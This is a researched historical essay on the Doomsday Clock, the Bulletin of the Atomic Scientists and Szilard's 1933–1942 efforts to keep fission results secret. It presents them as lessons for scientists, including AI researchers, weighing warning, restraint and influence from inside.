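# The Doomsday Clock and the Atomic Scientists as a Model for Scientists' Responsibility

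## The Doomsday Clock and the scientists who made it

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for a man-made global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project started in Chicago in 1945, announces the clock's time every January. Those scientists had helped develop the bomb and felt obliged to warn the world about it. Others have since urged biologists and AI researchers to give similar warnings about their own work, as have some researchers in those fields.

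To judge that advice one has to know what the atomic scientists were afraid of, and the fear starts with some arithmetic.

### Fission and the bomb project

Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. When a neutron (a particle with no electric charge) strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. A single split releases two or three neutrons and tens of millions of times more energy than burning a single molecule of fuel. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

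Suppose exactly two neutrons from every split each go on to split another nucleus. One split leads to two, two to four, and four to eight, so the running total roughly doubles with each round. After 80 doublings, the total is 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, which is roughly half a kilogram of uranium-235. Each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes about a microsecond. It releases as much energy as some 9,000 tons of TNT, with 99.9 per cent of it coming in the last ten rounds.

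In real uranium, some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. A small lump therefore cannot sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb must contain far more material than actually splits. In a reactor, operators keep the reaction steady instead of explosive by ensuring that, on average, one neutron from each split causes another.

The United States, with British and Canadian help, ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1945 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. A bomb needed either nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, an artificial element that also sustains a chain reaction. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made the plutonium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. Much of the early physics came from the Metallurgical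 Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor in December 1942. The project tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, most of the project's employees did not know what they were making, but the scientists did, and some had misgivings from the start.

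### Who founded the Bulletin

Met Lab scientists formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on 26 September 1945, according to AIP's *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*. The group's newsletter followed on 10 December. Yoe (2005) writes in *Nuclear force* that Hyman Goldsmith and Eugene Rabinowitch came up with the idea for it in a drugstore on 57th Street. The first *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago* was six mimeographed pages of news about Senate hearings on atomic legislation, the activities of other scientists' groups and local meetings. Robert Hutchins, who headed the University of Chicago, found $10,000 to help pay for it. In an editorial, the publishers asked Americans to work for international control of atomic weapons, a campaign that soon took over many of the publishers' lives.

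Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist, had been the main author of the Franck Report, a June 1945 memorandum in which Chicago scientists cautioned the government against using the bomb on Japan. Goldsmith was a physicist, as was John Simpson, the young Met Lab scientist who became the *Bulletin*'s first chairman. In October 1945, Simpson and Rabinowitch argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public and its leaders, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The *Bulletin* began with about 500 subscribers.

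The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now includes more famous names in its account of its founding. The editor's note in *A new abnormal* (2019) credited only the University of Chicago scientists. The *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists the founders as Albert Einstein, Oppenheimer and "University of Chicago scientists".

The older record supports the 2019 version. The physicist Hans Bethe (1981), who had chaired the magazine's Board of Sponsors since 1957, enclosed a short history with his letters to prospective sponsors. According to that history, Rabinowitch and Goldsmith started the newsletter, and Einstein headed the Emergency Committee, a group of scientists that supported it in its first years. Einstein and Oppenheimer are both on the list of sponsors from 1949, when the magazine became independent of the Chicago group. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) has itself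 written that Einstein established the Board of Sponsors and that Oppenheimer was its first chair. Physics Today's *New co-chair of atomic scientists calls on US administration* dates the board to 1948 rather than 1949, as in Bethe's history, but on either date the magazine had been published for more than two years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview*, Benedict, who ran the organisation from 2005 to 2015, was asked for her short list of founders. She named Rabinowitch, Goldsmith and Simpson, and mentioned Einstein and Oppenheimer only as the better-known names.

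So Einstein, who had not worked on the Manhattan Project, was a patron and Oppenheimer an early chairman of sponsors, and neither was a founder in the ordinary sense. The distinction matters to anyone who takes the founders as a model, because the people who began the *Bulletin* were working scientists at a single laboratory with access to a mimeograph machine, and the celebrities lent their names later.

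### From cover design to annual verdict

By 1947 the editors wanted a wider readership and a proper magazine cover, but had almost no money for one. They turned to Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter married to the Manhattan Project physicist Alexander Langsdorf, who did the work without pay. She first thought of using the symbol for uranium, then settled on the last quarter of a clock face because the scientists' arguments had made her feel that time was short. She set the hands on the June 1947 cover at seven minutes to midnight because it "looked good" to her eye.

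Benedict recalled that nobody at first meant to move the clock's hands. But after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the minute hand on the cover moved to three minutes to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* attributes that decision to Rabinowitch, after he consulted colleagues, along with every later one until his death in 1973. Benedict is less sure, and believes the identity of the person who first moved the hand has been lost. Nobody disputes Rabinowitch's later role. He talked constantly with scientists and policy experts in many countries, set the hand based on what he heard, and explained his decisions in the magazine.

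The hand has moved 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. The main settings, with the events that the *Bulletin* cited for each, are these:

| Year | Time to midnight | Events cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance on the cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than atomic bombs |
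| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation; their scientists begin to meet |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | Wars in Asia and the Middle East; French and Chinese bombs |
| 1972 | 12 minutes | First US–Soviet treaties limiting missiles and missile defences |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | US–Soviet dialogue almost stops |
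| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; deep cuts in arsenals |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean test; climate change |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Arms talks and a climate agreement in Copenhagen |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions; inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, with online disinformation making them worse |
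| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | "Failure of leadership" |

The 1991 setting fell outside the quarter of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. Since then the hand has moved away from midnight only once, in 2010.

In 2007 the board changed what the Clock measured. Until then midnight had meant nuclear war. Benedict, newly in charge of an organisation that was short of money, persuaded the directors to add climate change and to take account of the life sciences and other new technologies. She told the magazine's editor, Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that some directors resisted because they thought this would dilute the mission. The *Chicago Tribune* agreed with them. She answered that the founders had worried about technology in general from the beginning,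 and there is good evidence for that. Rabinowitch had written that he and his colleagues expected other "dangerous presents from Pandora's box" to follow the bomb as science advanced.

The *Bulletin* took up computing more gradually. When John Mecklin joined in 2011, it covered nuclear matters, climate and biosecurity. The biosecurity coverage grew into "disruptive technologies", and Mecklin used the new name to bring in AI. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, from 2016, Benedict's successor still ranked emerging technologies such as AI below nuclear weapons and climate change. The *Bulletin* has since begun a year-long AI reporting project with significant funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI.

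The Science and Security Board, which sets the time today, dates from 2008, when the old board of directors voted to split in two. A separate governing board took over money and management. The Science and Security Board's 18 members, whose backgrounds range from nuclear science to diplomacy and military history, meet twice a year under the astrophysicist Daniel Holz. They consult colleagues and the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, and announce their decision in late January.

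### Why 85 seconds

In January 2026 the board moved the Clock four seconds forward to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest in its history. More of its reasons concerned nuclear danger than any other threat. Russia's war in Ukraine continued amid veiled nuclear threats, India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. China was adding warheads, the United States was planning a missile defence system with interceptors in space, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was due to expire on 5 February. Holz said in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) that when the treaty ended, there would be nothing to prevent a runaway arms race for the first time in over half a century.

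On climate, the board cited record levels of carbon dioxide and the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy. In biology, it singled out "mirror life", hypothetical cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such cells might escape the normal checks on growth and spread through every ecosystem, and governments had no plan to prevent this.

The board treated AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. It worried that AI could help people design pathogens humans have no defence against, and would speed up the spread of disinformation. It criticised the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. Its most specific concern was military. The head of US Strategic Command had promised that a human would always decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but thought it conceivable that AI would be part of the systems advising that person.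 The board replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) that heavy dependence on systems nobody can see into would be a serious danger even if a human made the final decision. It proposed talks among the United States, Russia and China on military AI, and cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons.

Neither document discusses the possibility of AI escaping human control. The omission is odd because only seven weeks earlier Mecklin, who edited the statement, had talked about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and the idea that it might "kill us all".

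### The case against the Clock

The *Bulletin* uses no formula to turn these events into a time. The journalist Alex Barasch complained in *Slate* that it neither explains its method nor tries to quantify it. The psychologist Steven Pinker likes to point out that the Clock stood further from midnight in 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba, than in the much calmer year of 2007. Rabinowitch's answer to this kind of objection was that the Clock was meant to reflect basic changes in the level of continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* gives the same reason for the Clock not moving in 1962.

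That is a sensible thing for a clock to measure, but the board has not kept to it very strictly. It justified the 2026 setting partly by citing the fighting between India and Pakistan, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) reports ended after 88 hours. The board can probably reply that it reads such episodes as signs of a longer trend, but by that reasoning the Cuban missile crisis should have counted too.

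A second complaint is that the clock uses one hand to represent unlike dangers. A nuclear war could destroy cities within an hour, while warming does its damage over decades. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, called the mix a "grab bag of threats" that can induce paralysis. Bronson has conceded that climate change has no clear before and after midnight, but she defends the metaphor because the climate has tipping points from which there may be no return. Benedict's appeal to the founders' broad interests is a good defence of what the magazine prints. It is a weaker defence of the single number, because a reader who sees the hand move cannot tell whether the nuclear or the climate risk changed.

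The clock also has little room left to move closer to midnight. The board moved the hand by seven minutes in 1991 but by only one second in 2025. The updated *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* explains that the world is so close to the precipice that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. But a second on this clock has no fixed size, so readers depend on the accompanying text to know what it means. A return to three minutes, the setting in 1984, when the superpowers had all but stopped talking, would now count as a great improvement.

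Another concern is fatigue. Barasch doubted that "permanent, blanket high-alert" helps either policy or science. The *Bulletin*'s people insist that they want action, not fear, and Alexandra Bell, its president, calls the Clock a metaphor and "a call to action". Benedict defended it more bluntly, telling Mecklin that people make fun of the Clock but pay attention to it. CNN carried the 2007 announcement live, and the website now draws roughly 600,000 readers a month. This is evidence of attention, which a warning needs first, but the audience numbers don't show whether alarmed readers go on to do anything.

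Some critics suspect that the Clock is simply political. Ruth Adams, then the editor, told the *Chicago Tribune* in 1984 that the magazine's issues "are not partisan, political issues", though she added that its position was that security did not rest in nuclear weapons. Her claim of nonpartisanship has become harder to defend now that the board asks Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy".

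### Three things a worried scientist can do

The Clock is an example of *warning*, in which scientists tell the public about a danger they understand better than most people do and leave voters and governments to act. Warning requires little change to the scientists' own work, and its success depends almost entirely on other people.

A scientist can also *hold back*, for example by refusing a job, keeping a result out of print, or joining colleagues in a moratorium, an agreed and temporary halt to a line of research. But somebody else may do the work anyway.

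A scientist can instead stay and *steer from inside*, using expertise and access to influence what an employer or government does with the results. Insiders get a hearing that outsiders seldom get, but in the meantime they keep building the thing that worries them.

Before the *Bulletin*'s founders began warning the public, several of them had tried to influence government policy on the bomb through the Franck Report, written while the bomb was still secret. Years earlier, Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and later signed the report, had tried to keep the physics secret by asking his colleagues not to publish.

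## 1933 to 1942: secrecy about fission and fear of a German bomb

Szilard left Germany in 1933, the year Hitler came to power, and moved to London. Bernstein (1987) writes in *Leo Szilard* that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him that September as he crossed Southampton Row. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, and Szilard reasoned that an element that gave off two neutrons when it absorbed one could sustain such a reaction. Nobody yet knew which element might do this, because fission would not be discovered for another five years.

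### A secret patent

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea and asked the government to keep it secret, which the law allowed for weapons. He told officials there was a small but real chance of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share any dangerous results only with each other.

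According to the historian Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting the patent for money, and found secrecy alien to science. They were right about the chain reaction as Szilard then imagined it. He had in mind something like ordinary radioactivity, and he wanted to start his search with iridium, 15 places before uranium in the periodic table. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary." Grace was studying Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk.

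Weart and Wellerstein disagree about the purpose of the patent. Weart sees an attempt to control how others used the idea. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted attention and funding, because officials would have to see a secret military patent and might then pay for experiments. The patent failed either way, and Grace also concluded that it failed, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The failure may have been lucky. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* notes that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because success in the mid-1930s might have given Germany the bomb first.

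### The appeal of 1939

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard, who was now in New York, saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. He went to Enrico Fermi, who had just reached Columbia University from Fascist Italy, and urged him to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

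On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Joliot had shared a Nobel Prize with his wife, Irène Curie, and ran one of the few laboratories equipped to look for neutrons from fission. Szilard explained that he might cable some weeks later to ask for secrecy, and that he was writing so Joliot would understand the cable. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the team assumed Szilard had given up: "We simply published." Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

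The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They mailed their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. He disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication. When word of the French note arrived, Fermi said there was no secret left to keep, but Szilard answered that the most important number was still unpublished.

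That number was *n*, the average number of neutrons each fission releases. If *p* is the share of those neutrons that split another nucleus, the reaction grows only when *n* × *p* is greater than 1. The Columbia group's rough estimate was *n* = 2, so more than half of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus, even though other nuclei in the material could absorb them first. The group thought this made a chain reaction barely possible. Joliot's team got between 3 and 4. At 3.5, about 29% of the neutrons are enough. The true figure is about 2.5, which requires more than 40%, so the French error made a chain reaction look a good deal easier than it is.

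By the end of March Szilard's friends had a much better plan. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled it to his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot and Kowarski. Authors would send their papers to the journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised British support. The physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that the secret could be kept, but he agreed to the plan and drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to cooperate, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*.

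### Why Paris published

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard tried once more, and Joliot answered that he would publish. *Nature* printed the neutron count on 22 April.

The French had several reasons, which Weart reconstructed from their papers and recollections. Joliot believed that science should be open and international. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from a couple of refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. They also expected copies of private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And they had seen a misleading report from an American news agency that the Carnegie group had already observed neutrons from fission. The agency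 later described the French result as a confirmation. The Carnegie neutrons emerged seconds after the split and were too few to sustain a chain reaction, as Szilard explained by cable.

The French team also wanted to be first, because priority would help them raise money to develop nuclear power. They thought power was a near prospect but a bomb was remote, since they assumed it would take tons of natural uranium. Weart said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart's Interview* that they took out patents and offered to share them with the Belgian company that owned the Congo's uranium mines, in return for uranium. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says that Joliot and Fermi had a conflict of interest. That seems fair, but it does not make the French forecast of leaks unreasonable, and their point about bombs was correct for the only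 kind of bomb anyone had then considered.

The April paper soon persuaded George Thomson to warn the British government. It also prompted letters in Germany, from Georg Joos to the education ministry and from Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to the War Office. Weart concluded that the secrecy plan had come "within an inch of success" before failing disastrously. Grace held that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

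The 1939 effort to keep fission results secret probably did not come very close to preventing the German uranium project. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, trace the German army's interest to the first French report, published in March, which a later pact could not have withdrawn. They add that Harteck later said he wrote his letter because money for research was lacking, and a few months of silence would not have changed that. Ord reports that after hearing about fission, Fermi, Joliot and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Still, counting the neutrons was hard, and only Paris and Columbia were then doing it. A pact also needed to last only five months, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway after war broke out in September.

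### The journals go quiet

American physicists kept publishing, since their country was at peace. In February 1940 Szilard finished a long paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Szilard understood that this was a greater sacrifice for a young physicist than for an established one, and suggested a fund to compensate people who gave up publications. The government's uranium committee did nothing. At its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

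In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common and mostly useless form of the metal, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. Chemists could separate this element, plutonium, from uranium far more easily than anyone could separate uranium-235. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made the element that decays into plutonium but had not seen its connection to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

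Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had meanwhile found a way to coordinate secrecy about fission. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and persuaded its research council to set up a committee on publications. As head of the subcommittee on uranium, he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send him any paper touching on fission. His group would circulate it by mail among a few physicists, then either release it or hold it. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the writers' public spirit. France was falling as he wrote, and the editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Within weeks, physicists had stopped open publication of sensitive fission research in the United States without any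 government order.

The secrecy effort was impressively organised, and it lasted. Wellerstein considers it Szilard's most important contribution because the government's wartime secrecy grew out of it. Its effect on Germany is less clear. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Werner Heisenberg, independently worked out the new-element route to a bomb in the summer of 1940, within a couple of months of Turner, but he had neptunium in mind instead of plutonium. Popp and de Klerk say the Berkeley letter reached Berlin by July or August and led him to correct this. Ord thinks countries that could have learned from the letter overlooked it at the time, which seems true of the Soviet Union but not of Germany. Even so, the Germans did almost nothing with the idea. They had no working cyclotron, which they needed to make traces of plutonium, until 1944.

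### The graphite secret

A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Physicists had two good candidates: graphite, a form of carbon that was an ordinary industrial product, and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Heavy water absorbed even fewer neutrons than graphite but was very scarce, and its main source was one plant in Norway.

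Whether carbon could help sustain a chain reaction depended on how strongly it absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this absorption as an area in millibarns, with a smaller area meaning less absorption. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 millibarns, a very encouraging result. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi agreed.

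In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the corresponding measurement in Heidelberg. They put a neutron source inside a sphere of the purest graphite that the Siemens company made in bulk, and measured how far the neutrons travelled through it. The formula they used was

absorption = 1 / (3 × *N*² × *S* × *L*²)

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, *S* is carbon's tendency to scatter neutrons, and *L* is the typical distance the neutrons cover. Bothe got about 36 centimetres for *L*. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the correct value for graphite as about 50, and because the formula squares *L*, the shorter distance means roughly twice the absorption. After subtracting a little for impurities, Bothe arrived at 7.5 millibarns for carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that nothing above 7.8 could work. Bothe decided that graphite was no use without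 enriched uranium, and the German programme settled on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

This was long considered the great success of scientific secrecy. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) corrected the numbers in the wartime reports with modern data and simulated Bothe's sphere on a computer. They found that his graphite really was bad. Its absorption cross-section was about 7.7 millibarns, against 3.15 for pure carbon, because it contained about seven atoms of boron per million. Even that little boron mattered, because one boron atom absorbs as many neutrons as some 200,000 carbon atoms.

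Bothe had looked for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash. Much of the boron escapes during burning, for reasons chemists worked out only in the 1950s. Fermi ran the same test in New York within two weeks of Bothe, and more than half of the boron he expected was missing too. Both men had also used a value for *S* that was about a fifth too low. Park and colleagues think Fermi's 3.0 was close to the true value by accident, since the commercial graphite he used should have given a higher reading.

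The Americans had better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, two of their physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that made graphite from an unusually pure local petroleum coke, a solid left over from refining oil. With that graphite, Fermi's test assembly in May 1942 came within half a per cent of a self-sustaining reaction. Germany had depended on American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers badly needed whatever coke was available.

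Popp and de Klerk do not accept that graphite was hopeless. They cite a 1947 letter in which Siemens told Heisenberg that purer graphite would have been no problem, and a later analysis showing that a bigger pile could have worked even with Bothe's figure. Park and colleagues reply that Siemens was probably thinking of heating the graphite more strongly, which removes other minerals but leaves the boron, and that the bigger pile would have been impractical. Park and colleagues have the stronger argument on the chemistry.

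If Columbia had published its value for carbon, Bothe would have learned that his own was more than double it, and he would presumably have suspected his sample. But other clues were available. Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 millibarns from theory in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen detected the boron in April 1941. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly described graphite's merits in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. By February 1942 the German army knew that its sample contained some boron, and it still rejected graphite on the ground that nobody could make it purer. The secrecy may therefore have deprived the Germans of a useful hint, but it is hard to believe that it kept them from building a reactor. Grace similarly concluded that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed Germany somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because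 Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

### A bomb to answer a bomb

Szilard feared a German bomb, so he wanted to hold back results and have the United States start work on a bomb of its own. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and asked Albert Einstein, an old friend whose name Roosevelt would know, to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It urged the government to secure a supply of ore and speed up experiments.

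In response to Einstein's 1939 letter, Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed the date of the bomb at all, though many accounts start the Manhattan Project here. He argues that a similar committee would soon have appeared elsewhere in the government, and that by 1941 American officials had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult to build during the war. Ord's figures fit that view. The United States spent about $15 million on atomic work in the three years after the letter, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that.

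A more important document came from Birmingham, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, asked in early 1940 what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates had been discouraging. A member of Joliot's circle had published a critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 with a shell to reflect neutrons back. Frisch and Peierls realised that fast neutrons, straight from each fission, could drive an explosive chain reaction before the lump blew itself apart. They calculated that a pound or two might be enough. Their figure was too low, but even the true amount would fit in an aircraft.

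Frisch and Peierls sent a secret memorandum to the British government in March 1940. They argued that no shelter could protect people against such a weapon on a large scale, so the only effective reply to a German bomb was the threat of using a similar one. They urged Britain to begin work at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. They noted that the necessary physics was in print and that the Germans might well have had the same idea, though they did not claim to know that Germany was building a bomb.

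This is a serious argument, but it requires only that a German bomb be possible, so a lack of evidence of a German bomb project does not weaken it. The Germans could make the same argument. Heisenberg wrote in 1947 that the German army had set up its uranium group because Britain and the United States might develop atomic weapons, according to Europhysics News (2007).

A British government committee of experts, code-named MAUD, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about ten kilograms of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant would cost one fortieth of what the Americans later spent. The head of the American uranium committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. With Lawrence's help, he convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research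 for Roosevelt. The president gave his approval in October 1941, and by late 1942 the army was building factories.

Weart says that the Germans never worked out that pounds of uranium would be enough for a bomb. But the Soviet Union had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, from a British official with access to secret files, and learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943. Ord infers from such cases that important ideas leaked from the best-guarded project in history between two months and two years after the breakthrough. He concedes that the Soviet spy network was unusually good and that many of its sources believed in communism. Soviet scientists also guessed that America was working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

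### What Germany decided

The émigrés were right that Germany had a military uranium programme. In June 1939 the army created an office for nuclear physics, which Popp and de Klerk call the first of its kind in the world. After war began, the army recruited leading scientists, with Heisenberg as their chief theorist. In December he told the army that nearly pure uranium-235 could make an explosive far stronger than any other.

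But the German programme stayed small. It had fewer than a hundred staff and cost about two million dollars over the whole war, a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project spent. In December 1941, with the German advance halted outside Moscow, the head of army research asked whether the work could produce results within nine months, which it could not. After a long review in February 1942, the army handed the project over to civilian authorities. In June Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, heard from the scientists and concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war.

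Historians have long argued over whether Heisenberg and his colleagues failed to build a bomb or held back. Popp and de Klerk believe they deliberately avoided success, and list opportunities they did not take, such as using hundreds of tonnes of captured uranium. Park and colleagues conclude that shortages and rational priorities are enough to explain the lack of a bomb. In August 1945 British officials secretly recorded the captured scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England, as they heard about Hiroshima. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, most historians took the transcripts to confirm that German officials and scientists had simply thought a bomb could not be built in time. Whatever the scientists' motives, Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

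The Allies took more than two years to find that out. Szilard's Hungarian friend Eugene Wigner warned that Germany could have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. The Allies sabotaged the heavy-water plant in Norway, but Ord finds that they did surprisingly little spying on the German project until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. That November, American investigators following the armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then, after hearing that there was no German bomb to deter.

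### Could anyone have known?

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that the race was a mistake. In his account, the scientists campaigned for a crash programme because they wrongly believed that Hitler's government was racing to build a bomb, and the main result was that nuclear weapons arrived perhaps a decade earlier. His first piece of advice to AI researchers, who might one day convince themselves that they are racing a foreign rival, was to make sure that the race exists.

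The dates weaken the early part of this claim. When Einstein signed his letter, the German army had already opened its nuclear office, and Washington had nothing comparable. A perfectly placed spy in Berlin in 1940 would have reported that Heisenberg was working on uranium for the army and knew what pure uranium-235 could do. Roosevelt gave his approval in October 1941. The German army began to lose interest two months later, and until then there was no decision for anyone to discover. Belfield himself accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew.

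His case is much stronger from the spring of 1942, when there was a German decision to discover and the Americans had not yet begun to spend on a large scale. Even then, a report of that decision would have needed careful interpretation, because Speer could have changed his mind, and Popp and de Klerk think a determined German effort might have produced a few plutonium bombs before the end of the war. Good intelligence might have justified a slower American programme with regular reviews, but it might not have led to one, since the Allies continued their work after they learned the truth in late 1944.

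Belfield is also right that scientists' advocacy mattered, although Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant were more decisive than Einstein and Szilard. Einstein still blamed himself. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) reports that he said repeatedly in later years that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

The effects of a delay are mostly guesswork. Belfield reasons that the project's peak spending, 0.4 per cent of national income in a year, would have been harder to justify after the war, and that a bomb built after Stalin's death in March 1953 might have been easier to bring under international control. Ord makes a point that supports this argument. One of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be built at all, and without Hiroshima other governments would have had to pursue one without knowing it would work.

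A full decade still looks like a high estimate for the delay. Three fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge, mostly for separating uranium, while only a fifth went to the plutonium plants at Hanford, and any country that built reactors for power would have made plutonium in them. A slower start might not have been calmer, either. Wellerstein says the scientists who had worked on the bomb thought the worst possible outcome was several countries secretly developing nuclear weapons at the same time, which might have happened if nobody had yet tested one.

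## 1942 to 1945: doubt and dissent inside the Manhattan Project

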